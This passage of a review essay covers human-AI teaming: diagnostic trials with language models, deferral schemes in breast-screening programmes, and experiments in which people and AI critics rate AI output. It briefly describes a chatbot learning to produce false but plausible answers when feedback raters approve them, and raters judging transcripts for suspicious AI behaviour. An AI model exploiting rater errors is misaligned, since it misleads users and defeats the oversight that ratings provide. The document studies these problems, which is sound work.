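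Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, instructed GPT-4 to act as a collaborator. It produced its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's, and commented on where the two agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 doctors consulted it from the start, while others first answered alone.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. One group saw suggestions from GPT-5 after giving a first answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In about half, software listened in and suggested diagnoses and questions. At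 least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the European Union as a medical product. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave three cases of rheumatic disease to 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) report the results.

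| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors without AI | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Quality of diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 16 points above doctors without AI | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | Quality of diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 87% (90% in the abstract) | 85% consulting AI first, 82% answering first |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among up to three | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
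| Cusacovich and colleagues | Right diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | Not significantly different from doctors, with or without AI | 74.6% |
| ALLIANCE | Right diagnosis ranked first | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Three of the five trials found augmentation, but none established complementarity. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the teams' scores didn't differ significantly from the AI's, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers. In the kidney trial, the AI alone scored almost 20 points higher than the doctors who used it.

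AI also appeared to help more when the doctors working without it had no reference sources. In the two trials where this was the case, the gains were 20 and 12 points. In the trials where those doctors could search the medical literature or use other conventional tools, the differences were 2 points, 7 to 10 points, and about −2 points. The trials differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. A hospital deciding whether to buy such software needs to know what it adds to the tools its doctors already have.

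ALLIANCE also shows why a doctor's first answer is a poor baseline. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% among doctors who consulted Prof. Valmed, but it rose about as much, from 23.3% to 35.0%, among doctors who consulted conventional sources. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the 75% baseline is also the same doctors' accuracy before they saw the AI's answers, so some of the improvement to 82% might have come from a second look at the case.

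Doctors using Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206. Equal accuracy in less than half the time could justify using the software in a busy clinic, but three cases are too few to establish that accuracy is generally equal. The doctors also became overconfident. After using the software, they gave their diagnoses an average probability of 57%, but only a third were right.

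### Good advice that doctors don't use

The kidney trial is the clearest example of a team losing potential gains, mainly because doctors relied too little on the AI's advice. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. They were much better at resisting bad advice, with only one of 69 initially correct answers becoming incorrect after a wrong suggestion. Under-reliance was also the main problem in several of the clinical datasets that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi analysed. Radiologists reading chest X-rays have also given AI advice too little weight, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

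Exploratory analyses in ALLIANCE, by contrast, found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Cusacovich and colleagues also found a possible sign of over-reliance. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, 56.9% of the doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis, compared with 40.4% of those who couldn't. The difference wasn't significant after adjustment. Without the comparison group, all of the matching errors might have been blamed on the software.

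In the simulated consultations, AI helped mainly on hard cases. Doctors with AI were 43.9 points more accurate than doctors without it on the hardest quarter of cases, but 7.7 points less accurate on the easiest quarter. This resembles the aim of Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, who wanted a complementary model to help where people struggle. However, Cusacovich and colleagues counted a case as hard if the unassisted doctors in the same study often got it wrong. Some of those cases will have looked hard only because the doctors who happened to get them did badly, which exaggerates both the benefit on hard cases and the loss on easy ones.

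At least one experiment is an exception to the general finding that people advised by an AI don't outperform the AI alone. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found that medical students using a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the other students. They may have spent the extra time examining the model's suggestions instead of copying them, though the comparison can't establish that.

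Training doctors to use AI may also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model, compared with 42.6% in the other group. This gain is larger than any in the table, but the trials also differed in their doctors, settings and cases, so the course may not explain the larger gain.

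Meta-analyses of language models in diagnosis have found a much smaller average benefit. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found an effect size (g) of 0.20 for using a language model compared with working without one. Their update covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and gives a g of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.27, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). The estimate hardly changed while language models improved a great deal, which is weak evidence that better models alone won't make doctors much more accurate, because the update still includes the older studies.

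Both figures measure only augmentation. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also looked at studies that tested the AI alone, and found that people working with AI did not consistently outperform the AI on its own.

How the AI presents its advice may explain some of the variation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, a model's standard answer raised doctors' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though neither gain was statistically significant.

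Nearly all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases, which probably favour the AI. A written case contains a tidy set of facts that lead to one diagnosis, whereas a real patient's record is incomplete and full of irrelevant detail. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies in which language models beat people in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. The 20-point gap in the kidney trial is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a hospital would gain by replacing its doctors' judgment with GPT-5's.

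### Ordinary models and models trained for teamwork

None of the five trials in the table compared an ordinary model with one trained to improve the team's result. Goh and colleagues used GPT-4 and Bentegeac and colleagues used GPT-5, both general-purpose models. The software in the simulated consultations used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, neither of them trained further, and could look up more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot* describes Prof. Valmed as a language model that also retrieves information. Looking up guidelines may make a model's answers more accurate, but it doesn't teach the model which cases doctors get wrong.

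Everett and colleagues came closest to designing an AI for teamwork, but they changed GPT-4's instructions and the order of work rather than retraining the model. Having the doctor answer first was meant to combine two separate opinions. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer sometimes influenced its analysis. An adviser that leans towards the doctor's opinion is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes.

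The meta-analysis includes an experiment in which Hemmer and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier to defer to a person on images where it expected the person to be more reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the team classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This is clear complementarity, but the person and the AI handled different images, so the gain may come more from dividing the work than from the training. An ordinary classifier that passed the images it was least confident about to a person might have achieved some of the same gain.

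Vaccaro and colleagues did not record what each model's training had rewarded, so their averages can't show whether training for teamwork helps. The experiments and trials do show how much room such training would have to improve on ordinary models. In the kidney trial, an adviser that persuaded doctors to accept more of GPT-5's correct suggestions could have fixed up to 93 more answers without offering any new diagnoses.

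Training an adviser simply to be more persuasive would be risky. The doctors in the kidney trial needed to follow the AI more often, while those in ALLIANCE seem to have needed to question it more, so an adviser trained for one group could harm the other. The most direct test would randomly assign doctors to either an ordinary model or the same model after training on the team's results, with the same cases, interface and reference sources for both groups.

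## Deferral from recorded decisions to medical screening trials

The quickest way to test a deferral system is to run it on cases that people have already decided. For each case, researchers need the AI's output, the person's answer and the true outcome. They let the system choose whose answer to use, then count how often the chosen answer was right. A hospital with 10,000 old head scans, the radiologists' reports and confirmed diagnoses could do this without asking anyone for a new reading or putting a patient at risk.

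The method assumes people would have given the same answers if the AI had selected their cases. Suppose six of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and software correctly clears the 600 least suspicious mammograms. The radiologist now reads only 400, and the share showing cancer rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. The radiologist might find more of the cancers because they come up more often, or fewer because the easy cases no longer offer a rest, but a simulation that reuses the old answers would show no change.

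True outcomes may also be missing for the cases that matter most. If an AI flags a mammogram that radiologists had cleared, the records usually contain no biopsy to show whether the woman had cancer, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Researchers can check whether she later developed cancer, but that takes years, and a cancer that appears later may not have been visible on the original mammogram.

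Recorded decisions do at least come from real work. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, AI outperformed radiologists who read mammograms for a study. It only matched radiologists when researchers compared it with the decisions they had made in routine screening.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar used recorded answers to test whether training a model and its rejector together works better than training them one after the other. Their system pays a cost c each time it consults a person. One version of the joint method minimises

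ℓ(y, q·h + (1 − q)·m) + c·q

where y is the true answer, h is the person's answer, m is the model's prediction and ℓ is an ordinary training loss. The rejector's output q, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the system leans towards asking. If q is 0.9, the model's prediction makes up only a tenth of the blended answer. A mistake there costs little, so training can concentrate on cases where q is low.

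In use, the system must either ask a person or not. It asks when q is greater than (1 − q) times the model's confidence. If q is 0.4, it asks when the model's confidence is 60%, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 is less than 0.4, but not when the confidence is 90%, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 is more than 0.4.

The other version estimates the value of asking the person. One network predicts the true answer from the case, another predicts what the person would say, and a third predicts the true answer from the case and the person's reply. The system consults the person when the expected improvement is worth more than c. The joint version trains all three networks on the team's result.

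Wilder and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks, classifying galaxies and detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The galaxy images came from the Galaxy Zoo project, where volunteers sort them into five classes. One volunteer's label served as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 as the true answer, with 10,000 galaxies for training and 4,000 for testing. The cancer task used 127 slides that a panel of pathologists had read under realistic time pressure, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the true answers.

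For the version that estimates the value of asking, the table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which counts errors and a penalty for consultations. The range covers penalties from 0 to 0.2.

| Task | Size of model | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
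| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.3% |
| Lymph nodes, missed cancers count double | Two layers, 50 units | 1.7% | −0.7% to 2.3% |

Joint training helped most when the model was small, as Mozannar and Sontag also found. It helped somewhat more when one kind of error was worse than the other, since it then mattered more which mistakes the model avoided. Many of the differences on the lymph node slides were too small to distinguish from chance, since there were only 127 slides.

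The models specialised as intended. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. The separately trained model misclassified 29% of that group. The jointly trained model classified all of it correctly, but made more errors on a group that the pathologists read almost perfectly. This is the same trade as in the head-scan example at the start, but here it reduced the total loss by only about 2%, and the group where the pathologists made most of their errors contained only about 13 slides.

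### Splitting mammograms between AI and radiologists

Breast screening programmes are well suited to testing deferral because they keep large records of decisions and outcomes. The two relevant measures are sensitivity, the share of cancers found, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who are cleared.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system that decides the cases it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a radiologist. They used 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight German screening sites. Two sites not used in training supplied a test set of 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than the average radiologist, but the combination had higher sensitivity and specificity than either. The AI cleared 63% of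 the normal examinations without a radiologist and flagged the few it rated most suspicious as cancer.

A hospital can set the two confidence thresholds to suit its aims. One pair of thresholds in the study raised sensitivity to 93.3%, 6.1 percentage points above the radiologist's, but lowered specificity by 2.4 points. Another raised specificity by 2.5 points with almost no change in sensitivity.

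Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced a more general method called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; published in a journal in 2023). CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often an existing medical AI and the clinicians were right at each level of the AI's confidence. It then defers to the clinicians at the levels where they did better, typically the intermediate ones. Because past cases may be few, it smooths these estimates so that a handful of unusual patients doesn't change the levels at which it defers.

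CoDoC never changes the underlying diagnostic AI, which hospitals often can't modify for regulatory or commercial reasons. But this means the AI can't learn to specialise in what radiologists miss. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) says that a few hundred examples are typically enough to train CoDoC itself. The table gives both studies' breast screening results as sensitivity / specificity. Where two results appear, they come from different settings of the same system.

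| Test data | Radiologists alone | AI alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, one reader (Leibig and colleagues) | 87.2% / 93.4% | 84.6% / 91.3% | 89.8% / 94.3% |
| UK, one reader (CoDoC) | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 72.6% / 91.8% or 64.4% / 96.5% |
| UK, two readers and arbitration (CoDoC) | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% or 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US, a site new to the AI, one reader (CoDoC) | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 56.9% / 87.5% or 50.0% / 91.2% |
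| US, another AI, one reader (CoDoC) | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The standard there is double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. With CoDoC deferring to that process, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The false-alarm rate fell from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth, although the abstract gives 25%.

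Some of the gains involve trade-offs. In the first UK setting, CoDoC's sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points higher than that of the AI alone, but its specificity was 2.1 points lower. Per 1,000 women, that is about one more cancer found and 21 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues counted specificity as no worse if it stayed within five points. The result in the last row looks stronger, but its sensitivity figures are based on only about 30 cancers.

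The German and UK figures aren't directly comparable. Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, so two readers together necessarily had a sensitivity of 100%. The AI could get credit for finding a cancer that one radiologist missed but never for one that both missed. The UK figures include cancers that came to light later, some of which no reader could have seen on the mammogram.

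In chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial AI systems, raising their specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points. To see whether the other two could gain from any deferral rule based on their confidence, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a very flexible version of CoDoC on the test cases themselves. Even with that unfair advantage, it barely improved on the AI alone. Those two systems were the strongest of the five and much better than the radiologists, so their confidence scores were not useful for predicting which errors a radiologist would correct.

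*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while a model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. A system that divided the scans between them reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

### When radiologists see the AI's prediction

In these simulations, the AI's predictions don't influence the radiologist. Leibig and colleagues assumed the AI's confident decisions took effect automatically, so they didn't have to model how a radiologist would respond to them. Dvijotham and colleagues assumed clinicians read their cases independently of the AI. In most hospitals, though, the radiologist sees the AI's prediction.

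In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident but tended to make assessments less accurate when it was uncertain.

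Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they showed the correlation neglect described earlier. The researchers calculated that, unless training or a better interface can correct these mistakes, a hospital should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

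That conclusion favours delegation over advice, but it comes from a calculation based on the experiment, not from a hospital that worked this way. It also leaves a role for people, since the clinical history contained information the AI didn't have.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) later reported a similar result in a fact-checking experiment. People again responded too little to the AI's predictions, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, where showing them the AI's prediction added almost no benefit.

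### Two large studies of breast screening

Screening programmes have since used AI with hundreds of thousands of women. Eisemann and colleagues' PRAIM study in Germany used a version of Leibig and colleagues' approach, with software from the same company, Vara. The Swedish MASAI trial used a different system. Both studies compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
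|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI and without | 22 and 20 (first 80,033 women) | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Reading workload | Down 44% | Not directly compared |
| Cancers between screenings per 1,000, with AI and without | 1.55 and 1.76 | Left to later follow-up |
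| How cases were divided | AI chose one reader or two | Radiologists chose when to use the AI |
| Who decided on recall | Radiologists | Radiologists |
| AI alone as a comparison group | No | No |

In PRAIM, the software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. The radiologist first read these suspicious examinations without further help. The software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist judged the examination normal. This order let the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the warning, although the "normal" tags were visible from the start.

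The safety net warned radiologists about 2,233 examinations, and they changed their assessment in 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also overruled some of the AI's "normal" tags, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for the safety net.

Those 20 cancers belong to the complementarity region. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI alone had decided the examinations it tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is another simulation on recorded decisions, so it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they had before.

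PRAIM's main weakness is that radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. Some used the new software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then went back to their old software for the rest. One reason was that the new software at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the groups read with and without AI contained different kinds of cases, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

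The finding that recalls did not rise with AI depends on the adjustment. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues then gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the radiologists involved and the AI's prediction. This widened the difference in detection and removed the increase in recalls. A check in which the AI should have had no effect found an effect of only 0.8%, which supports the adjustment.

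Six of the ten extra cancers found per 10,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts. Some would never have caused harm, so finding more of them may lead to unnecessary treatment. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

MASAI avoids the problem of self-selection because it assigned women to AI-supported screening at random. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the riskier examinations. AI therefore determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but a radiologist read every one.

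AI support increased detection by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The table's recall figures come from an interim analysis described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers at screening helps only if it prevents harm later. A better sign of that is the number of interval cancers, which women develop between a clear screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported MASAI's final results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93.

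The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%. But the interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial wasn't large enough to show superiority. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are promising, but Gommers and colleagues present them only descriptively.

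Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. In the AI group, that is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at the control group's 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers.

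Over the whole period, doctors found about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Random assignment should have made cancer about equally common in both groups, so the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years or never caused trouble. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This makes early detection a more plausible explanation than in PRAIM, but it doesn't rule out overdiagnosis. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial did not assess longer-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

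### How well the simulations predicted practice

The software in PRAIM tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, close to the roughly 60% that Leibig and colleagues' main configuration cleared in the earlier simulation. Leibig and colleagues had assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net warning, but the radiologists in PRAIM accepted only 48% of those they saw. Until the follow-up results are in, nobody knows how many of the rejected warnings were missed cancers and how many were false alarms.

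The simulated gain in sensitivity, 2.6 percentage points over a single reader, also can't be checked against PRAIM's 17.6% increase in detection. The simulation included only cancers that at least one of two radiologists had found. In PRAIM, two radiologists read each scan in the comparison group, so much of the extra detection had to come from cancers that both would have missed.

Retrospective estimates of how many interval cancers AI could prevent look optimistic beside MASAI's result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from England's screening service, and the software flagged 25% of the cancers that had later appeared between screenings. MASAI's estimate of the reduction in interval cancers was about half that, although its confidence interval included 25%. Flagging an old mammogram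 is also easier than preventing an interval cancer, because in practice a radiologist must agree with the flag and further tests must find the cancer.

When the same researchers ran Google's software on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they found that its scores had shifted and had to recalibrate the thresholds. A deferral rule is especially vulnerable to such shifts because the thresholds decide which women a radiologist sees. A trial run like this can catch a shift before patients are at risk, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the AI.

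A randomised trial can show that, and whether a whole way of working does better than standard practice, but it can't easily show which part was responsible. MASAI changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so its results don't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. MASAI and PRAIM also don't test complementarity, because neither measured how the AI would have done alone. They compared AI-supported radiologists with two radiologists, so their gains are evidence of augmentation.

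ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did include AI alone. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This let the researchers compare different combinations of readers on the same women. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed on par with two radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers and led to 4% fewer recalls than double reading. "AI alone" replaced only the first readings, and people still discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone.

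England is now recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) and run at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). With more than six times as many women as MASAI, it could measure a 12% difference in interval cancers much more precisely if it follows the women for long enough.

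## Experiments in which people and AI check AI output

Besides working with AI systems, people judge them for developers, who rely on these ratings to train models and to evaluate finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters often approve false statements that sound right, the chatbot learns to produce more of them.

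AI systems now often judge answers more accurately than the people hired to do so. But if an AI does all the rating, it may miss the same errors as the model it is checking. The experiments below therefore test whether people and AI together can rate more accurately than the AI alone.

### Critics that help people find bugs

In an early experiment at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one, so they knew what a good critique should mention. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to earn high ratings.

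Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

In the human-AI teams, reviewers started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The teams did report fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT. Whether that makes them better depends on how much harm a false complaint does in training. McAleese and colleagues didn't test this by training a chatbot on the teams' ratings.

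CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

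CriticGPT's training did not use a team-aware loss. It rewarded critiques that contractors rated highly, whether or not a reviewer using them reached the right verdict. The trade-off between finding problems and inventing them also appears when AI reviews scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. AI reviewers tended to raise more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their comments were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often.

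### Sending uncertain fact-checks to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a narrower task, deciding whether a sentence written by a chatbot was accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

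The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro further trained on fact-checks written by people. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 remaining runs gave the verdict "accurate", its confidence was 60%.

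The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, recruited online, were right on 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then used confidence-based routing, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the raters' majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

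The gain was 280 × (0.713 − 0.605), or about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The team therefore achieved complementarity even though the AI was much more accurate than the raters overall. The 62% threshold was among the best for these sentences, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

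### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help raters with the sentences it handled worse than they did. They divided a pool of raters among ten conditions, one without assistance and nine with different kinds of assistance. In most of the nine, raters saw some combination of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. In a "debate" condition, they saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

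The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences in five of the conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on the sentences; it isn't a reported figure.

| What raters saw | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
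| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters much more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by about 15 points where the AI was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence also made raters significantly less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong. Neither the verdict alone nor the reasoning without a verdict had a statistically clear harmful effect.

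Quoted evidence with search results was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI can find useful evidence and still reach the wrong verdict, so a rater who sees the quotations but not the verdict can still draw the right conclusion. Debate contained about twice as much text as any other form of assistance, and it may have failed because raters stopped reading.

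All forms of assistance slowed raters down, and showing them evidence slowed them more than most other forms did. Paying raters extra for accuracy didn't remove the need for better design. Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on the AI too much.

In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unassisted raters. But the evidence may not explain the whole difference, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and some had become better at the task.

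In a later round, unassisted individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, possibly because of practice. Routing with a majority vote of unassisted raters reached 90.3%, and adding evidence raised this only to 90.5%. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Assistance that helps beginners may therefore hinder them once they have some experience. Even the practised raters were less accurate than the AI over the whole set, so the team still needed routing to outperform the AI.

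### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the result held beyond fact-checking. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and included web-search questions, long stories, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. In three sources, people read transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The other six tested skills that people might need when checking AI, but didn't involve checking an AI's output.

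The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and the 420 raters were not experts in the subjects. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI scored 98.3%, because the AI had made almost no errors for people to correct. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing thresholds. On the other 952 items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the raters' majority vote 49.9%. The best routing method scored 69.3%. This gain of 0.4 points is about four items, far too few to distinguish from chance.

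The next table shows how often each party was right, along with the AI's average confidence after calibration.

| Who was right | Items | Share of all items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

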